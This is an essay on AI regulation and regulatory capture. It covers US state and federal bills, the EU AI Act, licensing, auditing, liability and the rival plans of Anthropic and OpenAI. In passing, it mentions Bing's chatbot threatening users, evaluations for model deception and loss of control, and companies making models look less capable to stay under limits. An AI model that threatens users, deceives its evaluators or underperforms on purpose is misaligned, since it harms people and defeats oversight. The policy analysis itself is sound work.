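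Legislators in California and New York spent months arguing over whether the law should ever stop the release of an AI model, and decided against it. Federal officials then stopped a release, though no statute had set up a licensing system for AI models. They could act quickly because they didn't need a majority in Congress. But without such a statute, nothing obliges a later administration to do the same, and a company has less idea in advance of what it must show.

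Meanwhile, Anthropic was trying to shape a federal law. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

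Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". The terms were close to the company's earlier position, although its public support for regulation had led some people to expect a stricter draft. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic had wanted the state to act before any harm occurred only in narrow cases, such as an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

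Giving legislators a finished draft is a clear example of the help that Hall and Deardorff call a subsidy. The draft alone doesn't show whether Anthropic chose modest terms to suit itself or because it thought a stricter bill could not pass the Senate. The leak let the bill's critics object to particular clauses before a legislator had introduced them. If the draft had stayed private, they would probably have seen the clause on state laws only after it had gained committed sponsors.

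### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The first draft regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for the companies that build such models.

In November 2023, when the negotiations were almost finished, France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted developers of these models to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, who had become a prominent critic of the proposed rules.

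The three countries have about 47 percent of the EU's population, so with one more state they could have blocked the act in the Council. They did not get what they asked for, because the agreement of December 2023 made the rules binding. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes such a risk when a model's training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold that California later chose.

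They did win some concessions. Open-source models are exempt from some documentation requirements unless they pose a systemic risk, and developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply.

Mistral's lobbying may explain the French position, but President Macron also had his own reasons to want a European rival to American companies. When a government and a company want the same thing, evidence that they met can't show which one persuaded the other. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which angered members of the European Parliament who had heard the company argue for Europe's independence. The deal made that argument look insincere, but it doesn't show that ministers had known about the partnership.

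### The code of practice and the digital omnibus

The AI Act left much of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting from September 2024, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts, and campaign groups complained that this gave the companies privileged access.

The list of risks became shorter during drafting. An early draft would have required developers to assess their models for large-scale illegal discrimination. The final code, published by the Commission in July 2025, names four risks that developers must always assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Companies had asked for a shorter list, but some safety researchers also preferred to concentrate on the most serious dangers, so industry pressure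 was not the only cause of the change.

The code still went further than California's law, because it generally calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the act's duties apply to all of these companies.

That same month, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the act. The Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed a pause as part of a package of changes to digital laws known as the digital omnibus.

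The Commission wanted the rules for high-risk uses to start once technical standards were ready, with a final deadline in case the standards were late. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. In 2026 they agreed that the rules for uses such as hiring and credit would apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. The omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

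The official explanation was that the standards bodies had missed their deadlines, so companies could not know how to comply. The pattern of delays supports this, since the rules that depended on the missing standards were postponed and those that already had a code of practice were not. But company engineers sit on the committees that write the standards, and an industry that benefits from delay has little reason to finish them quickly. European leaders had also grown worried about competing with the United States, whose government was criticising the EU's digital laws. All of these pressures favoured delay, so their separate effects are impossible to measure from this one case.

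### Comparing the cases

Industry groups lost more often in these cases than readers of the final texts might think. They failed to stop SB 1047 or RAISE in the legislature or to get SB 53 vetoed, and the Senate rejected the moratorium. In Europe, three large governments could not keep general-purpose models free of binding rules.

The texts were mostly weakened outside contested floor votes. Wiener accepted the cuts to SB 53 in the last weeks of the session. Hochul negotiated the cuts to the RAISE Act after the legislature passed it and before she signed it. Colorado's law and the EU's rules for high-risk uses were changed after enactment but before they applied. A researcher who counted only whether a bill passed would record SB 53 and RAISE as defeats for the industry and miss most of what the industry gained.

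Both states kept the duties to publish a safety plan and report incidents but dropped the ban on dangerous releases. One reason may be that leading developers already published such plans, so the duty required little extra work. Political scientists would also expect opponents to focus on the clauses that could stop a product, because they have the most to lose from those.

None of the cases clearly meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. SB 53 comes closest on two of the three requirements, because an official document records that legislators moved the bill towards what its opponents wanted, and did so because of those opponents. The document doesn't show that the change left the public worse off. Dropping the audits was a loss if competent auditors would have existed by 2030; otherwise it was a sensible correction. The law still requires more of developers than California did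 before, so any capture was probably weak.

California's text then became the starting point for New York's, which suggests that the first state to act can limit what later ones do. But in 2026 Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill requiring yearly third-party audits, a provision that California and New York had both removed from their bills.

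## Which findings should constrain which proposals

Findings from political science can change the design of a proposal for AI regulation, but they seldom rule one out. A plan that needs Congress to revise a technical definition every year comes close to being ruled out, because legislatures leave most statutes unchanged for long periods. More often, findings lower a proposal's estimated odds of passing. Suppose a licensing law would prevent ten units of harm and has a 5 percent chance of passing, while a reporting law would prevent two units and has a 40 percent chance. The reporting law would prevent more harm in expectation, 0.8 units against 0.5.

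Findings are most useful when they change a proposal's design. For example, the auditor trial in Gujarat is a good reason not to let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, but it is no reason to abandon outside audits of AI models.

### Treating present politics as fixed

A forecast that a proposal can't pass may help cause it to fail. If advisers dismiss licensing as unrealistic, nobody writes a good licensing bill and specialists never get used to the idea, so legislators have nothing to pass when a disaster changes their minds. Forecasts also go out of date. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans but could move once Democrats take both chambers in January.

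This objection is stronger against some findings than others. A count of Senate seats applies for two years. The 60-vote rule lasts until the Senate changes it, and an auditor's fear of losing a client doesn't depend on who is in office. Advocates should therefore use seat counts to help decide when to push for a bill, and findings about auditors and regulators to help decide what it says, whenever they write it.

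For example, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). It is very unlikely to become law while President Trump can veto it, but keeping the text ready takes little effort. The sponsors' harder choice is whether to support a weaker bill in the meantime. In Krehbiel's model, a weak first law can block a stronger one later, but rejecting the weaker bill could leave the country with no law at all.

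### The findings, graded

In the table, "strong" means several kinds of evidence agree or a good randomised trial supports the finding. "Moderate" means the evidence is good but comes from a distant setting or conflicts with other results. "Weak" means the finding rests on a few cases or on comparisons that could plausibly be explained in other ways.

| Finding | Strength | Main evidence | Design choice it bears on |
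|---|---|---|---|
| Most policies barely change for years, then change a lot | Strong | Budgets in many countries; 98 US lobbying issues | Who can update definitions and thresholds |
| Blocking a law is much easier than passing one | Strong | Voting rules; records of Congress; lobbying studies | How much to ask of Congress, and what to give up for it |
| Auditors whom a company picks and pays hide its violations | Strong for pollution, moderate for AI | Randomised trial in Gujarat | Who selects and pays evaluators |
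| Business does best when no organised group opposes it | Moderate | Lobbying studies in the US and Europe | Whether to fund an opposing voice on technical rules |
| Officials favour likely future employers | Moderate | Patent examiners, though studies of securities lawyers and bank examiners point the other way | Who decides individual cases, and which jobs they may take next |
| Companies win concessions after a bill passes | Weak | A few well-known AI laws | How long to wait before a law takes effect |
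| Private contact before a draft shapes the rule | Weak | 19 transport rules | When officials must start recording meetings |
| A ready draft helps a law pass after a disaster | Weak | Interviews and case histories | Whether to write bills early |

The popular claims that average citizens have no influence on policy and that AI companies have already captured US policy are too poorly supported to base a proposal on.

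### Licensing

Under most rules, a developer can release a model unless an official intervenes, so a slow or timid agency helps the developer. Licensing reverses this, because the developer cannot release the model until the agency approves it. That makes licensing the strongest instrument for enforcement, but it is also the least likely to get through a legislature, since California and New York both dropped even a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

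Licensing also depends heavily on a few officials staying independent, and they would face the same temptation as patent examiners. A panel that publishes its reasons would be harder to influence than a single official, but it would take longer to decide.

David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, calls such a system a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait in line while China won the race. The length of the queue would depend on how many models need a licence and how many people test them. A legal deadline would shorten it, but legislators would have to specify what happens if the agency misses the deadline. If the model is then approved automatically, legislators can defeat the licence by underfunding the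 agency.

Sacks also fears that officials would use approval to control what models output, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Research on industry influence barely addresses this danger, which comes from politicians. Narrow legal grounds for refusing approval and quick access to a judge would reduce the danger. Senate negotiators from both parties have discussed letting the government block unsafe models and letting companies challenge those decisions in federal court. Companies already face government interference under the existing system. In June, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline with what the company says was about 90 minutes' warning.

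### Disclosure and incident reporting

Disclosure is the easiest of these instruments to pass, as California and New York showed. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that reporting incidents to Congress and protecting whistleblowers might win enough support from both parties to override a veto.

Disclosure rules run into difficulty later, when companies decide what to write. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. Having two documents fits the theory of cheap talk, but it doesn't prove bad faith, since only the legal filing exposes the company to penalties. In that theory, a report that nobody can check conveys little,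 so disclosure rules need inspections, penalties for lying, or employees who can safely contradict the company.

Reports can also supply the evidence for later laws. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell point out that Microsoft never published a public report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. They argue that regulation should first aim to help people identify and study AI's risks. This is another reason not to limit reports to incidents that have killed or injured someone.

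### Outside evaluation and private verifiers

Outside evaluation tries to solve the shortage of expert officials by using experts who work elsewhere. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that the government go further by deciding what level of safety it wanted and licensing private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any that failed to meet its goals.

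Competition among verifiers could make tests better, but it could also make them more lenient. Suppose a developer pays a verifier $20 million a year and will leave if the verifier reports a serious flaw. The verifier's licence is worth $300 million. If the government has a 5 percent chance of catching a dishonest report and revoking the licence, the verifier loses $15 million on average by lying, which is less than the $20 million it would lose by reporting the flaw. If the chance is 10 percent, the average loss from lying rises to $30 million, and the verifier does better by being honest. The government therefore needs enough experts to recheck some of the work, though fewer than it would need to do all the testing itself.

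A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create a market of this kind. According to amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, large developers would publish safety frameworks and undergo yearly audits. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire licensed verifiers. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would check every year whether the market was open and independent.

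The high bar protects small developers but leaves verifiers with very few customers. A verifier with two clients would lose half its income if one left, so it could depend on its clients more than the auditors in Gujarat did. amuseonx worries instead that a shortage of verifiers would leave developers waiting. Having officials assign verifiers and pay them from a common fund would address the dependence but not the shortage. Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory government review, which avoids dependence on clients but requires many more expert officials.

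Evaluators also need someone to act on what they find. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, quotes the banking law scholar Julie Andersen Hill on the comparison between bank supervisors and the evaluators Anthropic invited into its offices in September. Bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity or change its managers, while the evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill thinks evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company selects them, restricts them and can ignore them. She adds that bank supervisors have missed major failures and that critics have accused them of growing too close to the banks.

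Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, similarly warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluations may accomplish little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

### Liability

Liability depends least on the five assumptions about legislators and agencies. Courts can apply general law on negligence and defective products without a new statute, and nobody has to update a list of dangerous models. In Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks argues that leading developers already face massive liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. The EU is going further with strict product liability rules, which take effect on 9 December, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Under strict liability,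 an injured person must show that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless.

The threat of liability is weakest against the largest harms. Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the owners can lose only the company, so their expected loss is $10 million. They have too little reason to spend money on safety unless the law also makes them buy insurance. Liability also depends on victims discovering what went wrong inside the company, which is hard without records or incident reports.

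Companies can lobby against liability as well. Congress capped the liability of nuclear operators in 1957 and gave gun makers broad protection from lawsuits in 2005. For AI, the most likely version is a clause that shields companies from lawsuits if they follow the safety rules. If those rules were weak, people would be worse off than with no rules, because they would lose their existing right to sue.

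### Thresholds that somebody must update

A fixed compute threshold can become too broad or too narrow. It covers a growing number of ordinary models as developers use more computation, but a dangerous model may fall below it if developers find training methods that need less.

A bipartisan bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make the Energy Department test any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the department could propose a new definition of the models covered, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Every update would therefore face the filibuster and the president's veto. Research on punctuated equilibrium counts against this design more clearly than against any other.

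It would help to reverse the default and let the agency's new threshold take effect unless Congress voted to reject it, so that the update would stand even if Congress were gridlocked. Legislators would give up some control, companies could still sue, and the agency might be slow. Dickinson describes how procedural demands and legal risk have made agencies avoid rulemaking and rely on informal guidance. A statute could allow a shorter procedure for changing one number within stated limits and keep the full procedure for new duties.

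### A new agency or an existing one

The evidence on where to put AI regulation is thin. A new agency could concentrate on AI and wouldn't start with a duty to promote an industry. But if it regulated only a handful of companies, those companies would be its staff's most likely future employers. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned for a cabinet-level AI agency that could inspect laboratories and order a shutdown. Those powers would make the choice of its leader one of the industry's most valuable lobbying targets.

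Existing departments already have staff and legal powers, but they also have other aims. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Commerce Department, which the FRONTIER Act would put in charge of licensing verifiers, has a similar conflict because it promotes American business. The Energy Department has secure laboratories and many employees with no interest in an AI career, but it also promotes AI research. A separate safety office with its own budget inside an existing department would be quicker to set up than a new agency, but a hostile secretary could weaken it more easily.

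### Federal preemption

Preemption makes every other mistake in a federal law harder to fix. If Congress passes a weak rule that overrides state laws, gridlock keeps it in place and the states can't experiment with better ones. If the federal rule is only a minimum, a state can still respond when Congress doesn't. But companies may then have to follow many sets of rules, and amuseonx argues that a company shouldn't need fifty legal opinions to release one product.

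The states' power to regulate also gives supporters of strict rules bargaining leverage, because companies want one national standard and need 60 votes in the Senate to get it. A permanent federal override of state laws would give up that leverage. One compromise would be to let the override expire while keeping the safety duties in force. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the side that dislikes the result of inaction has to offer more, so companies would have to make renewing the override attractive to supporters of state laws.

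### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with five elements but rejects a general pause. The fullest list of details comes from HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column:

- Developers would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
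- Evaluators with access like that of employees would work inside every frontier company.
- For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
- An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without adequate safeguards, even if they posed no imminent danger.

Legislators are paying attention to the plan, and the Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the Democrats' victories and public concern have raised the chance of a safety law. Passing the plan intact is much harder. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably overcome a filibuster but would struggle to survive a veto, because an override would also take 290 votes in the House, where Democrats will have at least 250 seats. Legislators would probably keep the risk assessments and cut the powers to block models, as they did in California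 and New York.

The power to block models also depends on measurements that don't yet exist. Pankit Desai, who heads a cybersecurity company, says in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that nobody can enforce capability thresholds until someone develops ways to measure capability. He adds that Amodei concedes the measures are unfinished. A vague threshold would give an agency wide discretion, and so give companies more to lobby over.

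The waiting period is better suited to a weak agency. Counting 60 days takes little judgement, so it is the kind of blunt rule that works better in Laffont and Tirole's model when capture is a risk. Officials couldn't see what a company was doing with a model internally, so the rule would work only if the embedded evaluators could check. The main loophole is the proposed exception for safety research, because a lot of work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more capable.

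Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. In the same article, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei says nothing about controlling the regulator, despite saying much about controlling AI. Research on agencies supports this worry. It matters most who appoints the evaluators, who pays them and who can overrule them.

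### Altman and Brockman's plan

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes the limits as shared industry standards and says the first test should be whether people can monitor the model.

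Companies could adopt such standards without the votes of 60 senators or a president's signature. But each company would have to measure its own models and stop when the standards required it, even though stopping would cost it money and its rivals might continue. OpenAI says it accepted a real competitive disadvantage in September by pausing work on its most capable models, without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. The plan therefore needs either a law or a reliable way for companies to check on one another.

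OpenAI suggests basing the limits mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, but it depends on the text used and on how the model divides that text into pieces. A limit would give companies a reason to make their models look worse than they are. A developer can also make a model more useful after its initial training, for instance by teaching it to use software tools, without improving its prediction of ordinary text. An outside body would need to choose the test, keep the text secret and combine the results with other tests.

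An agreement among competitors to hold back their products also resembles a cartel, and Sacks calls it one. A limit on the best models would give weaker rivals time to catch up, so it might not protect the leaders as a cartel usually does, but it could spare all the leading companies the cost of racing one another. Antitrust officials would need to see the terms and confirm that the companies hadn't also agreed on prices or customers.

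### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks calls Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argues that big laboratories can absorb the plan's fixed costs but small developers of custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

Compliance costs can burden smaller companies more, as Sacks says. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10 percent for one that earns $500 million. Sacks can also cite the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, which would have defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what HotAir says the leading models now use. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher. Sacks argued that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

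He also questions the evaluators. In September he said that METR, a model-testing nonprofit that Amodei had suggested as an evaluator, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If such a body could delay a rival's model, Anthropic might benefit even without asking for a favour.

There is also considerable evidence against the view that Anthropic wants regulation to shut out competitors. A company with that aim would want a single national rule that overrode state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and says that obeying the new rules shouldn't protect a company from liability. In 2025 he publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He also says that the rules Anthropic supports apply entirely or disproportionately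 to frontier companies. The waiting period would slow Anthropic's own research, and the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Critics reply that a company falling behind would also want its rivals to slow down.

The charge of capture doesn't yet meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because capture is an outcome and Congress hasn't passed the plan. Even as a forecast, the charge lacks evidence that the rule would leave the public worse off than a feasible alternative, or that Anthropic intends to exclude rivals. Sacks also has interests of his own as a venture capitalist.

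The charge is reasonable, however, as a criticism of the 10^25 threshold. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies. A revenue test like the FRONTIER Act's would address much of his objection. With a $5 billion minimum, a $50 million compliance cost would be at most 1 percent of a covered company's revenue. But the test would exempt a small company with a very dangerous model. If Congress passes a version of the plan, researchers could check whether new developers stop entering the market and whether evaluators with ties to Anthropic treat its rivals more harshly.

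### What the remedies would cost

Paying evaluators from a common pool has the best evidence, though the Gujarat trial tested it only together with other changes. Money is not a serious obstacle. A developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years would pay about $33 million a year under a 1 percent levy, so six such developers would provide $200 million a year. Finding enough evaluators with no ties to the companies they might test would be harder. Whoever runs the pool would also become a target for lobbying.

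The evidence for cooling-off periods is weaker. Federal law already bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a time after they leave, but mostly lets them take a job in the industry immediately. Such a rule would not prevent the favouritism found among patent examiners, which occurred before they left. Banning officials from taking industry jobs would address it, but would also make recruitment harder, which worried Tabakovic and Wollmann. Keeping officials out of decisions about companies with which they are discussing jobs would hurt recruitment less, but would not cover those who only hope for an offer.

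Publicly funded advocates could oppose companies on technical questions that campaign groups can't afford to follow. Many American states already pay an office to argue for consumers when utilities ask to raise their prices. In *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (2014), Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that state commissions allowed electricity companies lower returns where such an advocate existed. States that create these offices may also favour consumers in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. It would also be less obvious which interests an AI advocate should represent, because the public wants both safe models and cheap, useful ones.

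It would cost little to have officials log whom they met and which clause they discussed, starting before they publish a draft. Researchers have used records of meetings at the White House's regulatory review office to study lobbying there, but it is less clear that logs change what officials decide. Some conversations would move to restaurants and private phones, and the paperwork might burden small groups more than it burdens companies with large legal departments.

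Review dates are popular but have a mixed record. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states followed. Around a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took so much time. A review date that only requires a public report is safer than one that ends the law, since opponents of an expiring law can get rid of it by doing nothing.

Automatic triggers update a law without a new vote. Social Security benefits have risen in most years since 1975 because the law ties them to a price index, while the federal minimum wage, which isn't indexed, stayed at $7.25 from 2009 to at least 2025. An AI law could set its compute threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. But this formula would depend on companies reporting their own training runs, whereas the price index comes from a trusted statistical agency. A threshold that rose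 automatically could also exempt models that were still dangerous, so the law should let the regulator override the formula.

The evidence that drafting bills before a crisis works is weak, but it is worth trying because it takes only some of a few specialists' time. Legislators could also add a draft to a bill that Congress has to pass. In late 2026, they were negotiating to add three export-control bills, all of which Amodei supports, to the yearly defence bill. Companies can prepare drafts too, so public-interest groups that wait for an accident may find that legislators are already working from an industry text.

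### Capture as an argument for no regulation

Dickinson uses the risk of capture to argue against almost any AI-specific law. He worries that such laws would entrench established firms. He also argues that legislators know too little about a new technology to write good rules, and that bad rules stay in force after the technology has changed. General law gives companies less to capture, because it applies to everyone and judges develop it one case at a time.

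Each step has some support, especially the claim that bad rules last. But companies also lobby against having any rules. An industry that blocks a rule that would have served the public, or removes the parts that would have worked, harms the public as surely as one that has lobbied successfully for a barrier to entry. This kind of capture is harder to see because there is no statute to criticise.

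Casper and colleagues describe how industries in the debates over tobacco, acid rain and climate change promoted doubt and said that governments needed more evidence before acting. They note that many people who now call for more evidence have no motive to delay regulation, but also that five of the 17 people who wrote one prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. In all their historical examples, the danger turned out to be real. A fair test would also include cases in which waiting for evidence prevented a useless or harmful rule.

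The choice therefore depends on how likely strong capture is and how much damage it would do. Suppose an AI rule would bring net benefits of $4 billion if industry merely weakened it and a net loss of $1 billion if industry captured it completely. The rule is worth passing unless the chance of complete capture is above 80 percent. If the net loss from complete capture were $20 billion, for example because the rule protected two companies from competition for decades, a 17 percent chance of it would make the rule not worth passing. Dickinson's case is therefore strongest against permanent licences that could keep out new developers, and weakest against a duty to report accidents.
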